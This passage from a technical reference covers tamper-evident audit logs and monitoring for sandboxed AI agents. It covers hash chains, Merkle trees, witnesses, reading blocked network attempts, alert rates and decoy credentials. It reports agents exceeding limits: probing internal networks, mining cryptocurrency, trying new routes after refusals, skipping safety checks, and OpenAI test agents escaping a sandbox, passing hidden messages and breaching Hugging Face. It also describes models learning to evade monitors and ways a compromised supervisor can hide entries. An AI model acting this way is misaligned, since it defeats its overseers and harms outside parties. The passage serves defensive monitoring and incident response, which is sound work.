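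They also point out that a machine with a reliable, fast connection does not need any of this, because it can send each entry to another machine as it writes it. Most supervisors have such a connection, so sending copies should come first. Replacing keys is then most useful for entries that accumulate on the supervisor during an outage.

An attacker would probably most want to delete the last few entries, since those record the break-in. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* shows that replacing the keys does not fully prevent this. If the attacker cuts a log of 500 entries back to 480, every remaining MAC is still valid. Schneier and Kelsey end each finished log with a closing record. The attacker cannot forge one at entry 481 because the key for that entry no longer exists. But while the log is still open, the trusted machine can't tell that 20 entries are missing.

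Ma and Tsudik also describe the mistake of verifying only the last MAC. A checker may do this because that MAC covers the newest hash, which depends on every earlier record. But an attacker with the current key can change old records, recompute the hashes and produce a valid last MAC. The old MACs will no longer match, but only a checker who verifies all of them will detect the change.

Their own remedy folds each new signature into a single running signature and erases the separate ones. The attacker cannot reconstruct the running signature from 20 entries earlier, so the shortened log fails the check. However, the failed check does not identify the bad entry, and an old backup containing an earlier running signature would let the attacker roll the log back to that point.

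### Merkle trees

To confirm one entry in a hash chain, a checker has to process every entry from that one to the end. This is easy for an operator who reads the whole log anyway, but awkward for a customer who wants to check only one entry, especially if the other entries concern other customers.

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes differently, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains. The logging program hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the tree head. A log with four records looks like this:

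```
             head
           /      \
         ab        cd
        /  \      /  \
       a    b    c    d
       |    |    |    |
       1    2    3    4     (records)
```

A customer who holds the head can confirm that record 3 is in the log without reading the other three records. The operator supplies record 3 and two hashes, d and ab. The customer hashes the record to get c, combines c with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd. If the result equals the head, record 3 is in the log.

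Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log with 1,048,576 entries (2 to the power of 20), the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, compares the two structures for a log of 80 million events. A hash chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that one event was in the log, while the prototype's proof took 3 kilobytes. The prototype could add 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine computed the signatures. An agent that makes a few hundred connections per run would add events far more slowly than either rate.

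Schneier and Kelsey assume that the logging machine is honest until someone breaks into it, whereas Crosby and Wallach assume that it may be dishonest from the start and require it to prove two things on request. A membership proof shows that a particular entry is in the log, as in the example above. An incremental proof takes an older head and a newer one and shows that the newer log begins with all the entries of the older one. Their design also lets the operator of a log with a retention limit delete expired entries and prove that it deleted no others.

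A dishonest operator can still keep two versions of the log and show one to the customer and the other to an auditor. Each version's proofs all verify against its own head, so the customer and the auditor discover the fraud only if they compare heads. Crosby and Wallach therefore assume at least one honest auditor and some way for recipients to exchange heads. They argue that if nobody asks for a proof, the log is not tamper-evident, whatever its structure.

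A hash chain is enough for an operator that only wants to check its own agents, but a Merkle tree is worth the extra code when outsiders will check individual entries.

### Witnesses and heartbeats

All these methods depend on someone keeping a record of what the log looked like earlier. A witness is a party outside the operator's or supervisor's control that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. In the toy example, the witness stores "3 entries, 943". If someone edits the download record and rebuilds the chain, the hash at entry 3 becomes 633. If someone removes the curl entry, the log has only two entries. A checker can detect either change by comparing the log with the stored values. If the log has grown since, the checker recalculates the chain up to entry 3 and compares that hash with the stored one.

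A witness that stores a 32-byte hash and an 8-byte count every minute needs only about 21 megabytes of storage a year. It never receives the contents of the log, so it cannot restore a deleted entry, and the operator still needs a second copy of the log.

The time between reports to the witness limits how much an attacker can hide. If the witness receives a hash every minute, an attacker who takes over the supervisor can remove up to a minute of entries without contradicting any hash the witness has received. An agent can do a lot in a minute, so the supervisor should also send a new hash before any irreversible action.

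The choice of witness depends on who needs to trust the log. If the operator distrusts only the agent and the supervisor, a machine under another account is enough. If it also distrusts its own administrators, someone else must control that account. A customer has no reason to trust either arrangement. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* notes that an operator using Kuan's package can run the witness itself, but that this proves nothing to its customers. Kuan has an interest in this argument because he hopes to fund his work by selling a hosted witness, but the argument is correct.

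An operator with many supervisors can also use a protocol described by Schneier and Kelsey, in which each machine enters another machine's latest hash in its own log. An attacker who has taken over one supervisor would then also have to alter the others' logs to hide a change to that supervisor's log. The protocol adds almost no overhead, but it does not protect against an administrator who controls all the machines.

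If a witness receives nothing new for an hour, the agent may have been idle or the log may have stopped. To distinguish the two, the supervisor adds a signed entry, called a heartbeat, to the log at a fixed interval, even if nothing has happened, and the witness checks that it arrives. Ma and Tsudik noted that a log with entries at a fixed rate would expose truncation, but considered this impractical because real events come irregularly. However, only the heartbeats need a schedule, and one every ten seconds adds just 8,640 entries a day.

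The supervisor should put the heartbeat in the same chain as the ordinary entries and send it through the same code, because a heartbeat sent by a separate timer may continue after the recorder has failed. Even then, the heartbeat only confirms that the recorder is running. An attacker who controls the supervisor can keep sending heartbeats and leave out all the other entries.

### Airlock's outside ledger

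Airlock combines most of these methods. Abdollahi and colleagues run a logging service next to the supervisor, in the virtual machine that the agent cannot reach, and send its records to Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only Microsoft service.

The logging service records each policy it loads, each file decision, each connection that the sandbox opens, and each connection or name lookup that leaves the machine. It keeps the last two separately so that a reader can compare what the sandbox requested with what went out. Records reach the outside ledger in these steps:

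1. The service converts each record to a standard form, numbers it and adds it to a SHA-256 chain.
2. It groups the records into windows, which last two seconds by default, and builds a Merkle tree for each window.
3. It writes one ledger entry per window, containing the range of record numbers, the tree head, the latest hash in the chain and the records themselves.
4. The ledger returns a signed receipt, which the service stores with the window.

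For each new HTTPS connection, the service immediately closes the current window, and a gate holds the connection until the ledger has stored its record. File accesses, name lookups and unencrypted web requests go ahead without waiting. If nothing happens, the service writes a heartbeat every ten seconds.

A ledger entry can hold only 8 kibibytes, so the service includes as many records as fit and gives a count of the rest. If an attacker deletes the local log, the contents of the records that didn't fit are lost. If each record takes up about a kilobyte, like the package download in the previous section, only about eight fit per window. A busy agent would exceed that, so the operator should keep the full records in a second store and use the ledger mainly to check them.

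The signing key shows who wrote a ledger entry but not which software the writer was running. At startup, the service therefore makes the machine's attestation report the first record in the chain. The report covers the signing key's certificate and an identifier for that startup, and every later ledger entry includes the same identifier. If someone copied a genuine report to the beginning of a forged log, the key or the identifier would not match, and a checker would notice.

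If an attacker later takes over the supervisor's machine, the records already in the ledger stay intact, provided that Microsoft's service works as described, but records written after the takeover are not guaranteed to be accurate or complete. The attacker can also erase records of the last few seconds of file accesses, name lookups and unencrypted requests, but not of any HTTPS connection that opened before the takeover. Name lookups and unencrypted requests can both carry secrets, so a stricter operator should refuse unencrypted web traffic and make lookups wait too.

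Abdollahi and colleagues repeated their 12 tasks with the ledger switched on. Each new HTTPS connection took 259 milliseconds longer on average, mostly because the ledger's median response time was 213 milliseconds. A task opened 14.6 such connections on average, largely to call the model, so the delays totaled 3.8 seconds per task. The mean task time rose 4%, from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds, which is slightly less than the delays alone would add, presumably because the runs varied. Recording file accesses added almost no time, taking only 0.16 seconds in the run with the most requests, about 236,000.

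The added delay is small partly because the gate holds connections rather than individual requests. Once a connection to an approved host is open, the agent can send many requests through it without another wait. Holding every request for 259 milliseconds would add 52 seconds to a run with 200 sequential requests.

A smaller operator can get much of the same protection without special hardware. The supervisor can send its entries to write-once storage under another account and give the entry count and latest hash to a witness every minute.

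### Who writes, signs and witnesses the record

Two other projects make different choices about who keeps the record. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a program that holds an agent's login keys in secure hardware and signs each login on the agent's behalf. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a program that records what agents do on a person's own computer.

| | Who writes the record | Who signs it | Who witnesses it |
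|---|---|---|---|
| halo-record | A recorder inside the agent's program | Nobody | Anyone the operator chooses, but only if the operator turns this on |
| Agent Authenticator | The program that holds the keys | The same program, with a key that it regularly replaces | Every service the agent logs in to, and an outside registry of hashes |
| PunkGo | A separate program, from what the agent submits | The same program, which signs the tree head | Nobody yet |
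| Airlock | The supervisor's virtual machine | The same machine, with a key tied to its attestation | Azure Confidential Ledger |

halo-record is the easiest to install, since a developer can wrap an agent with one line of code. But an agent that can run code could switch off a recorder inside its own program or feed it false records. A witness would then store the hashes of a false log. The package is useful for showing a customer that the vendor has not edited the log since, as long as the agent itself is not the suspect.

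Ganesan's design has the most convincing witnesses because every login message carries the latest hash of the log. A code-hosting site and a cloud provider would each have evidence of any later edit if they kept the hashes and were willing to produce them. The program writes a record whenever it signs or refuses to sign, and a signed heartbeat shows whether it is running. An administrator can stop the program, but others can prove that this left a gap.

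However, the design covers only actions that need a login. None of the three connections in the package update needs one, so the authenticator would not observe them. The harness could report them, and the log would label them as reported by the harness. Ganesan has not built the system yet, so there are no measurements of its cost or reliability.

PunkGo is a working system that stores its log in a Merkle tree. In one test, Zhang changed a stored event directly in the database, and the proof for that event failed against the original tree head. The proof for one entry in a log of 10,000 is 448 bytes, and PunkGo handles about 400 actions per second, which is fast enough for personal use. It does not defend against a user with administrator rights rebuilding the whole tree. It can export signed tree heads, but no outside party keeps them yet.

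A larger problem is that PunkGo's log relies on the agent's own reports. The agent runs commands itself and then submits hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the format of the submission but not whether it is true, and a command that the agent never submits leaves no entry. PunkGo also does not log refused actions, so the curl entry would be missing. Zhang argues that agents cannot probe for weaknesses indefinitely because each attempt uses up part of a budget. But in the published sequence of steps, a forbidden action fails before PunkGo deducts anything, so this kind of probing appears to use none of the budget.

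### Altered, removed and never recorded

People often call a log "complete" or "tamper-proof" without saying which of three claims they mean.

| Claim | What supports it | What can still make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered an entry | A chain or tree whose hash a witness holds | An edit made before the hash reached the witness |
| Nobody removed an entry | The witness's count and regular heartbeats | A removal before the count reached the witness |
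| No action went unrecorded | A supervisor that handles every action and writes the entry first | Another route out, a fault in the recorder, or a takeover of the supervisor |

Cryptography can help show whether entries were altered or removed, because someone could fingerprint those entries while they existed. It cannot show that every action has an entry, because an unrecorded action has no fingerprint to compare.

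Suppose the sandbox in the package update has a second network route that the operator has overlooked, and the setup script uses it to reach downloads.example.net. The supervisor's log contains only the two allowed connections and misses the most important one, but it still passes every check. The sequence numbers have no gap, the hashes match, the count matches the witness's record, and the heartbeats arrive on time.

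The halo-record documentation correctly says that a chain held by the operator cannot prove completeness, since the operator could delete records or never write them. It then offers the witness as the solution to both problems, but the witness solves only deletion. If the recorder never wrote an entry, the count that the witness received was already too low. Zhang's proof of "completeness" is similarly limited to actions that the agent submits and PunkGo accepts.

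The claim that nothing went unrecorded holds only if all traffic passes through the proxy. A second control beyond the proxy, such as a firewall at the network's edge, can help to check that claim because it counts connections independently. If the firewall logs 15 connections from the supervisor's machine and the supervisor's log contains 14, one connection has no entry, even if every hash in the log is valid.

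## How to read blocked attempts

Most blocked attempts in an audit trail have ordinary explanations, but a few are the first sign that an agent is working against its limits. They are convenient to investigate because the log records what the agent tried and the operator has no damage to repair first.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training a coding model called ROME, describes a case in which firewall alerts were the first evidence of what an agent was doing. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a misconfigured network rule or a break-in from outside, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals and in several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own training records, the traffic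 coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The tasks did not call for any of this activity. In one episode, the firewall did not stop the agent from opening a remote-access tunnel to an outside machine.

### Five causes of a refusal

A reader of the log should sort refusals by cause before deciding how serious they are.

| Cause | How it might arise in the package update | What usually confirms it |
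|---|---|---|
| Missing policy entry | The installer needs a host that the operator forgot to list | The task or the project's documentation names the host |
| Background software | A tool checks whether a newer version of itself exists | The same program makes the same request in every run, often before the agent's first command |
| Mistaken address | The agent drops a letter from files.pythonhosted.org | One or two attempts, then a request to the correct host |
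| Instructions from untrusted text | A README file tells the agent to upload its settings somewhere | The host name first appears in something the agent read |
| Search for another way round | After a refusal, the agent looks for the component elsewhere | New destinations or methods follow the refusal |

The quickest check is to search the transcript and project files for the host name and find where it first appears. In the package update, downloads.example.net appears in the project's setup script, so ordinary software triggered the refusal. If the project needs the component, the refusal also points to a missing policy entry.

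NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime blocks unauthorized agent network connections during development by default?* (2026) recommends using refusals to find missing entries, which the operator can add while the sandbox is running. This is efficient, but an operator who approves every blocked host will eventually approve one that an attacker planted. The operator should search for the host name before approving it.

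An agent that tries to get around a refusal is not necessarily hostile. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that reviews the agent's tool calls in place of a human approver. It also lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: eagerness to help beyond what the user authorised, an honest mistake, planted instructions, and a goal of the agent's own. Anthropic's internal incidents were examples of the first. One agent met an authentication error and searched settings files for other access tokens. Another repeated a failed deployment with an option that skipped the safety check.

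### Features that separate them

Suppose the package update had gone differently after the first refusal. The entries below are invented.

| Time | Audit trail | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:41 | DENIED curl to downloads.example.net | Setup script running |
| 14:02:43 | DENIED curl to downloads.example.net | Setup script running |
| 14:03:20 | DENIED python to mirror.example.org | New tool call: download the component from a mirror |
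| 14:03:58 | DENIED curl to 203.0.113.77 | New tool call: use the numeric address instead |

The second entry adds almost no information, because scripts commonly retry a failed download. The other two are more informative because the agent itself issued those commands, each time trying a different route to something the proxy had already blocked.

Repetition alone is therefore weak evidence. In Collabnix's workshop, the instructor blocks pypi.org and asks an agent to install a package. The agent runs the installer, runs it again with an option that overrides a Python safeguard, and then requests the package's page with curl, which returns a 403 error. A monitor that only counts blocked requests might flag this run, although the agent was trying to follow its instructions and contacted only the host it had been asked to use.

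An agent that tries another route after a refusal deserves more attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt. OpenAI reports a more serious sequence from 9 July 2026. An agent that had broken out of its test sandbox tried to reach the internet. The outbound network controls blocked it, and it then got out through the package service. OpenAI is now adding alerts for agents' attempts to get round a network restriction, whether or not they succeed.

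Requests for administrative paths are even stronger evidence, because ordinary work rarely produces them. Installing packages only requires downloading files, not changing a package service's settings or creating accounts there. One such request justifies an alert even if the service refused it.

Destinations unrelated to the task are harder to detect automatically because someone has to define what the task needs. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) suggests watching for jobs that contact systems they have no reason to use, such as a data-processing job that queries the cloud provider's metadata service or a store of secrets. Rapid7 sells security monitoring, but an operator can follow this advice without buying anything by keeping a short list of expected destinations for each type of job.

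Comparing runs can make a refusal more or less alarming. If the same refusal appears in the first few seconds of every run that uses a certain tool, the tool is almost certainly responsible. If agents in a few runs with unrelated tasks all try the same unusual path, they may have read the same planted text or exchanged messages.

The operator should also compare refusals by task, because agents probe more when they are stuck. The test behind the Hugging Face incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. OpenAI also found that agents probed more when tools or internet access they expected were not working. A cluster of refusals on one task may mean that the task is broken, and fixing it could prevent more attempts than adding another rule.

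### Unusual traffic at an allowed proxy

An agent can also probe a service that it has permission to use. The supervisor then logs ALLOWED, and any refusal comes from the service. The evidence is in the outcome records, so the reader has to check response codes and byte counts as well as the supervisor's decisions.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) points out that normal traffic at a package proxy is monotonous. Connections are short, downloads are small, and most requests succeed. It recommends alerts on four departures from that pattern:

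- a connection that stays open
- bulk data moving outward
- a run of requests for packages that do not exist
- any call to an administrative route.

The sample log entries in this reference contain the data for these alerts. The supervisor can compute a connection's length from two timestamps, read the amount of outbound data from the byte count, and detect missing packages from a series of 404 ("not found") responses. The proxy can record connection lengths and byte counts without decrypting the traffic, but it cannot see response codes or paths. The alerts on missing packages and administrative routes therefore require decryption, unless the service keeps its own log.

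The operator has to base the alert limits on its own traffic. An installer that searches two package indexes will get a 404 for every package that only one of them holds, so an alert after five missing packages would be useless there. The operator can measure a few weeks of ordinary builds and set each limit just above the normal range. Those weeks may include some probing, so somebody should check the extreme values before treating them as normal.

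### How many alerts are real

Probing is rare, so even a good alert rule produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs involve probing, and an operator can choose between two rules. The looser rule might flag any run with refusals at two different hosts, and the stricter one might also require a new tool call after the first refusal.

| | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probing runs that the rule flags | 90% | 70% |
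| Other runs that the rule flags | 2% | 0.1% |
| True alerts | 9 | 7 |
| False alerts | about 200 | about 10 |
| Total alerts | 209 | 17 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 4% | 41% |
| Reading time at 15 minutes each | 52 hours | 4 hours |

With r for the share of probing runs that a rule catches (its recall), f for its false-alarm rate and p for the share of runs that involve probing, the formula is

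share of alerts that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Because p is so small, the false-alarm rate matters far more than recall. Even with 100% recall, only 10 of the looser rule's 210 alerts would be true, which is hardly an improvement.

The stricter rule misses two more of the ten probing runs, and the operator has to decide whether finding them is worth 48 hours of reading. It may be if the agents have strong hacking skills, but it probably isn't if they are updating packages in a sandbox without credentials.

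A second check can remove many of the looser rule's false alerts. Suppose a model or a script reviews the rule's 209 alerts, keeps 90% of the true ones and dismisses 95% of the false ones. A person then receives about 18 alerts, of which 8 are real. Anthropic's classifier works this way. Its fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage, which re-examines only what the first one flagged, cut this to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions getting through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is a rough figure because Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to measure misses on, compared with 10,000 real tool calls for false alarms.

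A low false-alarm rate per action can still produce false alarms in many runs. If the classifier judged 200 actions in a run and its errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce at least one false alarm in 55% of harmless runs. Actual figures are lower, partly because many routine actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a refusal. At a similar rate, an operator who raised an alert for every run with a refusal would get about 1,000 alerts in 10,000 runs, and at most 10 of them would be real under the assumption above.

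The true share of probing runs is uncertain and depends heavily on the work. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered alerts of moderate severity. Many of these came from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. If one in 10,000 runs were probing, only about one in 15 of the stricter rule's alerts would be real. But OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitoring used to focus on internal coding rather than research workloads, where its agents broke out. An operator should not apply a rate from routine programming to tests of hacking skills.

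Snowflake, a data company, has published a rare count of what reviewers found when they examined such alerts. Its detector examines whole sessions, including the user's request and the agent's tool calls, so the figures cover actions that succeeded as well as blocked attempts.

| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
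| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |
| Total flagged | 610 | 100% |

At most 8% of the flagged sessions were real cases, even counting all the unresolved ones. Most of the rest were legitimate tasks that resembled attacks, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. These are Snowflake's own figures, and the company says they do not measure accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions. They also do not measure how much the detector missed, since that would require reviewing sessions it had not flagged. The detector mainly looks for people misusing agents to carry out cyberattacks, although some of the confirmed cases were agents that had exceeded their instructions.

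Snowflake's reviewers must give a reason for every verdict, and the system stores the verdicts in an append-only record. A supervisor's operator should do the same. After a few hundred verdicts, the operator can calculate what share of a rule's alerts are true instead of guessing.

### Decoy credentials and addresses

Another way to reduce false alarms is to plant something that no legitimate task needs. A decoy credential looks like a working key but gives no access, and the proxy raises an alert if it appears in a request. A decoy address is a host name, perhaps in an old settings file, and connecting to it only triggers an alarm. The idea is older than AI agents, and *PHANTOM* (2026) traces it to Spitzner's work on fake accounts, files and database records, and to the "honeywords" of Juels and Rivest, which are false passwords stored beside real ones to expose anyone who steals and cracks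 the list.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys on agents that were trying to export records from a mock web service. In a first trial, the service had a real flaw (a debugging page that displayed a working key) and decoys elsewhere. The agent read the key, exported the records in six requests and never touched a decoy.

Ghifiardi then put the decoy where the real key had been and ran 60 sessions with a small model, 20 under each of three conditions.

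| Debugging page | Successful exports | Agents detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Displays the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Displays a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key prevented every export, so the decoy only identified the client that had tried. The experiment also suggests putting decoys where an agent would search after a refusal, such as the file where a key used to be, because an agent that already has a working route does not explore.

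Innocent users can trigger a decoy, contrary to the usual assumption. In a later trial with several agents, one agent had a legitimate task and the correct key in its instructions, but it visited the debugging page, used the key it found there instead, and was cut off. Ghifiardi therefore advises treating the use of a decoy as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding with a reversible measure such as a 15-minute suspension. The study covers one artificial service and two small models, and larger models may behave differently.

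More capable agents might also recognise a decoy and avoid it. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks, notes that attacking agents can do this and cites work in which agents skipped hosts they suspected were decoys. An untouched decoy is therefore very weak evidence that an agent behaved well. Decoys should vary between runs and look like the real items around them, so that they are harder to recognise.

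Credential injection makes decoys easier to use because the agent holds no real keys to confuse them with. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype that puts decoys only in the text the model reads and gives the real credentials only to the program that runs the tools, so a legitimate tool call never uses a decoy. With OpenShell, an operator could put a decoy beside the usual placeholder and have the proxy search outgoing requests for it. The search would work only on decrypted traffic and would miss a decoy that the agent had encoded.

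### What the refusal should tell the agent

A clear refusal makes later entries easier to interpret. If an agent tries another route after being told that a policy blocked its request, that is much stronger evidence that it is trying to get around the block than a second attempt after a timeout, which is weak evidence.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith, look for a safer approach and not try to get round the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software returns control to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. The agent therefore needs only one more attempt after most false alarms.

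For the package update, a suitable message might be:

> Network policy blocked downloads.example.net, which is not on the list of allowed hosts for this run. The block is intentional, so trying again will not help. Do not look for another route. If the task can go on without this host, continue and mention the refusal in your report. Otherwise, stop and ask for access.

The refusal message names the host and gives the agent something legitimate to do. It should not list the permitted hosts, explain how close the request came to matching a rule, or reveal how many refusals trigger an alert, because an agent looking for a gap could use any of these. The full reason belongs in the audit trail. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, similarly counts a guardrail test as successful only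 if the action had no outside effect and the block left a complete record of what the agent attempted and why the guardrail stopped it.

The message also has to reach the model. In the package update, the proxy responds to curl, but the setup script discards the response and the model sees only "optional component unavailable, continuing". The supervisor can solve this by sending a copy of the message to the harness, which adds it to the next tool result. A limit like Anthropic's should count the agent's tool calls rather than individual connections, because one badly written script could use up twenty refusals in a second, before the model sees any of them.

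### Intent, permitted harm and silence

A refused request shows that a program asked for something the policy did not allow, but not why it asked. The attempt to reach the numeric address in the invented log could come from an agent that is determined to escape or from one that thinks the name lookup is broken. A reviewer can look for the reason in the transcript but may not find it. In that case, the log entry should list the cause as "unknown", not "malicious".

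Some of the most harmful actions produce no refusal. Assaraf notes that an agent can do damage while receiving only success codes. OpenAI's agents built their first message board with credentials that OpenAI had given them and without exploiting any flaw, so an alert based on refusals would have missed it. Rules for permitted traffic, like those for the package proxy, catch some of these actions.

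A log without refusals has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have stayed within its limits, the rules may be so loose that they block almost nothing, or the agent may have used a route that the supervisor does not observe. The allowlist helps to tell these apart. A month without refusals is fairly reassuring if the policy allows only two hosts and one program and the operator has confirmed that no other route exists. It means little if the policy allows all of github.com and every major cloud provider, because misconduct could go through those hosts without being refused.

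### Training on the signal

A company that trains its own models could lower an agent's score whenever the proxy refuses a request. Refusals would probably become rarer, but the agent might have learned to stop trying or to try in ways that the proxy does not refuse.

The available evidence comes from other kinds of monitor. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studied models that could earn a high score by cheating at the task, and penalized them whenever a monitor detected cheating. The monitor was either another model that judged the output or a probe that checked the model's internal activity for signs of cheating. With both types, the model kept cheating, learned to evade the monitor, and gained little or no real skill. Simulated monitors that were less accurate, but whose errors followed no pattern, worked better as penalties.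 This suggests that predictable errors do more harm than frequent ones, because models can learn to exploit a pattern.

This is a problem for an allowlist, whose blind spots are completely predictable because the proxy always passes a request that matches a rule. Penalising an agent for refused requests could well reduce direct attempts to reach unlisted hosts, since the agent cannot persuade a proxy to accept one, though it might persuade a model acting as judge. But the penalty would not discourage misuse of permitted services, and might encourage it. This is a prediction, as none of the studies described here tested a penalty for refused network requests.

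A low monitor reading after training does not show that the model rarely cheats. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) repeated the same training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run. The monitor's reading fell almost to zero both in runs where the model rarely cheated and in runs where it cheated almost all the time.

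These results favour keeping some signals out of training. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes this argument for a model's written reasoning. If training does not score the reasoning directly, the reasoning may still contain intentions that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. Limited exposure may not destroy such a signal. OpenAI accidentally let graders score the reasoning in some training runs and concluded that this did no clear damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. But a deliberate penalty on every refusal would be a much stronger pressure than accidental scoring in some runs.

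Ignoring the attempts during training is not safe either. The training runs behind the Hugging Face incident showed that rewarding an agent for solving a task by getting round a restriction can reinforce the habit. The least risky correction is to withhold the reward for any success gained this way and to fix the tasks that cannot be solved properly. The ROME team instead trained its model on examples of agents completing tasks safely. OpenAI plans to go further and use reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour throughout training.

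A company that does penalise refusals should keep at least one other measure, such as decoys or the records of a second firewall, out of the scoring. If both fall, the agent is probably making fewer attempts, but if only refusals fall, it has probably learned to avoid triggering the proxy's rules. Operators who never train a model can create a weaker version of the same problem by choosing the model or prompt that produces the fewest alerts, so they also need a measure that they didn't use to make the choice.

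## What to do when the log raises an alarm

An operator who gets a credible alarm should take six steps, in this order: preserve the record, cut the agent's network access, stop related runs, revoke credentials, notify anyone affected, and reconstruct what happened. The first four may have to happen within minutes, so the operator must decide beforehand who can order them and which signals trigger them automatically. In one unusually well documented case, OpenAI's agents gave warning signs for two months before they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

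### Two months of signals at OpenAI

The table follows the technical report by OpenAI and separates what staff could see at the time from what the later investigation found.

| Date in 2026 | Visible at the time | Response | Found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | No alert described | None described | An agent whose task needed files from the internet tried to get out through OpenAI's internal package service and failed |
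| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None described | Agents had been leaving each other notes since 12 May |
| 27 June | An alert for a port sweep, a search for open services on the internal network. Responders traced it to a test of hacking skills and found agents using the package service as a message board and relay | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | Agents had become administrators of the package service the day before |
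| 5 July | An alert after the package service failed. Responders found that someone had taken it over with administrator rights | Staff took the service offline, kept its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July | Agents were back on the internet on 8 July |
| 9 July | The network controls refused an agent's connection. No alert described | None described | The agent got out by another route, and agents broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July |
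| 19 July | An alert for unusual account activity linked to the package service | Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours later | This activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and blocked the test | The two companies had been investigating the same agents |

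All three alerts came on a weekend. The last arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59, they had broken out of a container and taken control of the machine it ran on. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

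OpenAI discovered its link to the break-in almost by accident. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by unidentified agents, and the next day OpenAI got in touch as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data were affected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been.

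Most of this chronology relies on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI chose the dates for the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and those dates excluded the events in May. The investigators and OpenAI also agreed that the investigation would not cover the company's handling of the incident.

### Whether better logging would have been enough

On 27 June, responders knew that agents in a hacking test were exchanging messages through the package service and using it to move through the network. That was reason enough to stop the test, and a more detailed log would have added little. The events up to early July therefore do not support the suggestion in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* that the biggest lesson may be how little anyone can see of what agents do.

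OpenAI reports that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it a week earlier. If staff had attached every related alert to one incident file, whoever decided to resume testing on 7 July could have read about the May sighting and the June alert first.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds gaps in both monitoring and governance. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, claims more than OpenAI's technical report, which says only that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. Rebuilding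 the package service was a serious measure, yet agents got around it within two days, so an earlier response might still have failed.

Better monitoring would have helped more after 9 July. OpenAI's report gives no sign that anyone noticed the refused connection, and the company did not recognise the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for. A page on 10 July would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, which the responders on 27 June had not done.

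### Who can act, and what should happen automatically

The thresholds below are starting points, which each operator should adjust to its own traffic.

| Step | Who holds the authority | What should trigger it without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the record | The supervisor. Only someone outside the agent's team can later permit deletion | Any alert |
| Cut network access | The supervisor or the on-call responder | Use of a decoy credential, a request for an administrative path, a new route tried after a clear refusal, or a missing heartbeat |
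| Stop related runs | The on-call responder, without the consent of the team that owns the runs | The same forbidden destination in three runs, a connection that bypassed the supervisor, or no answer to a page within 15 minutes |
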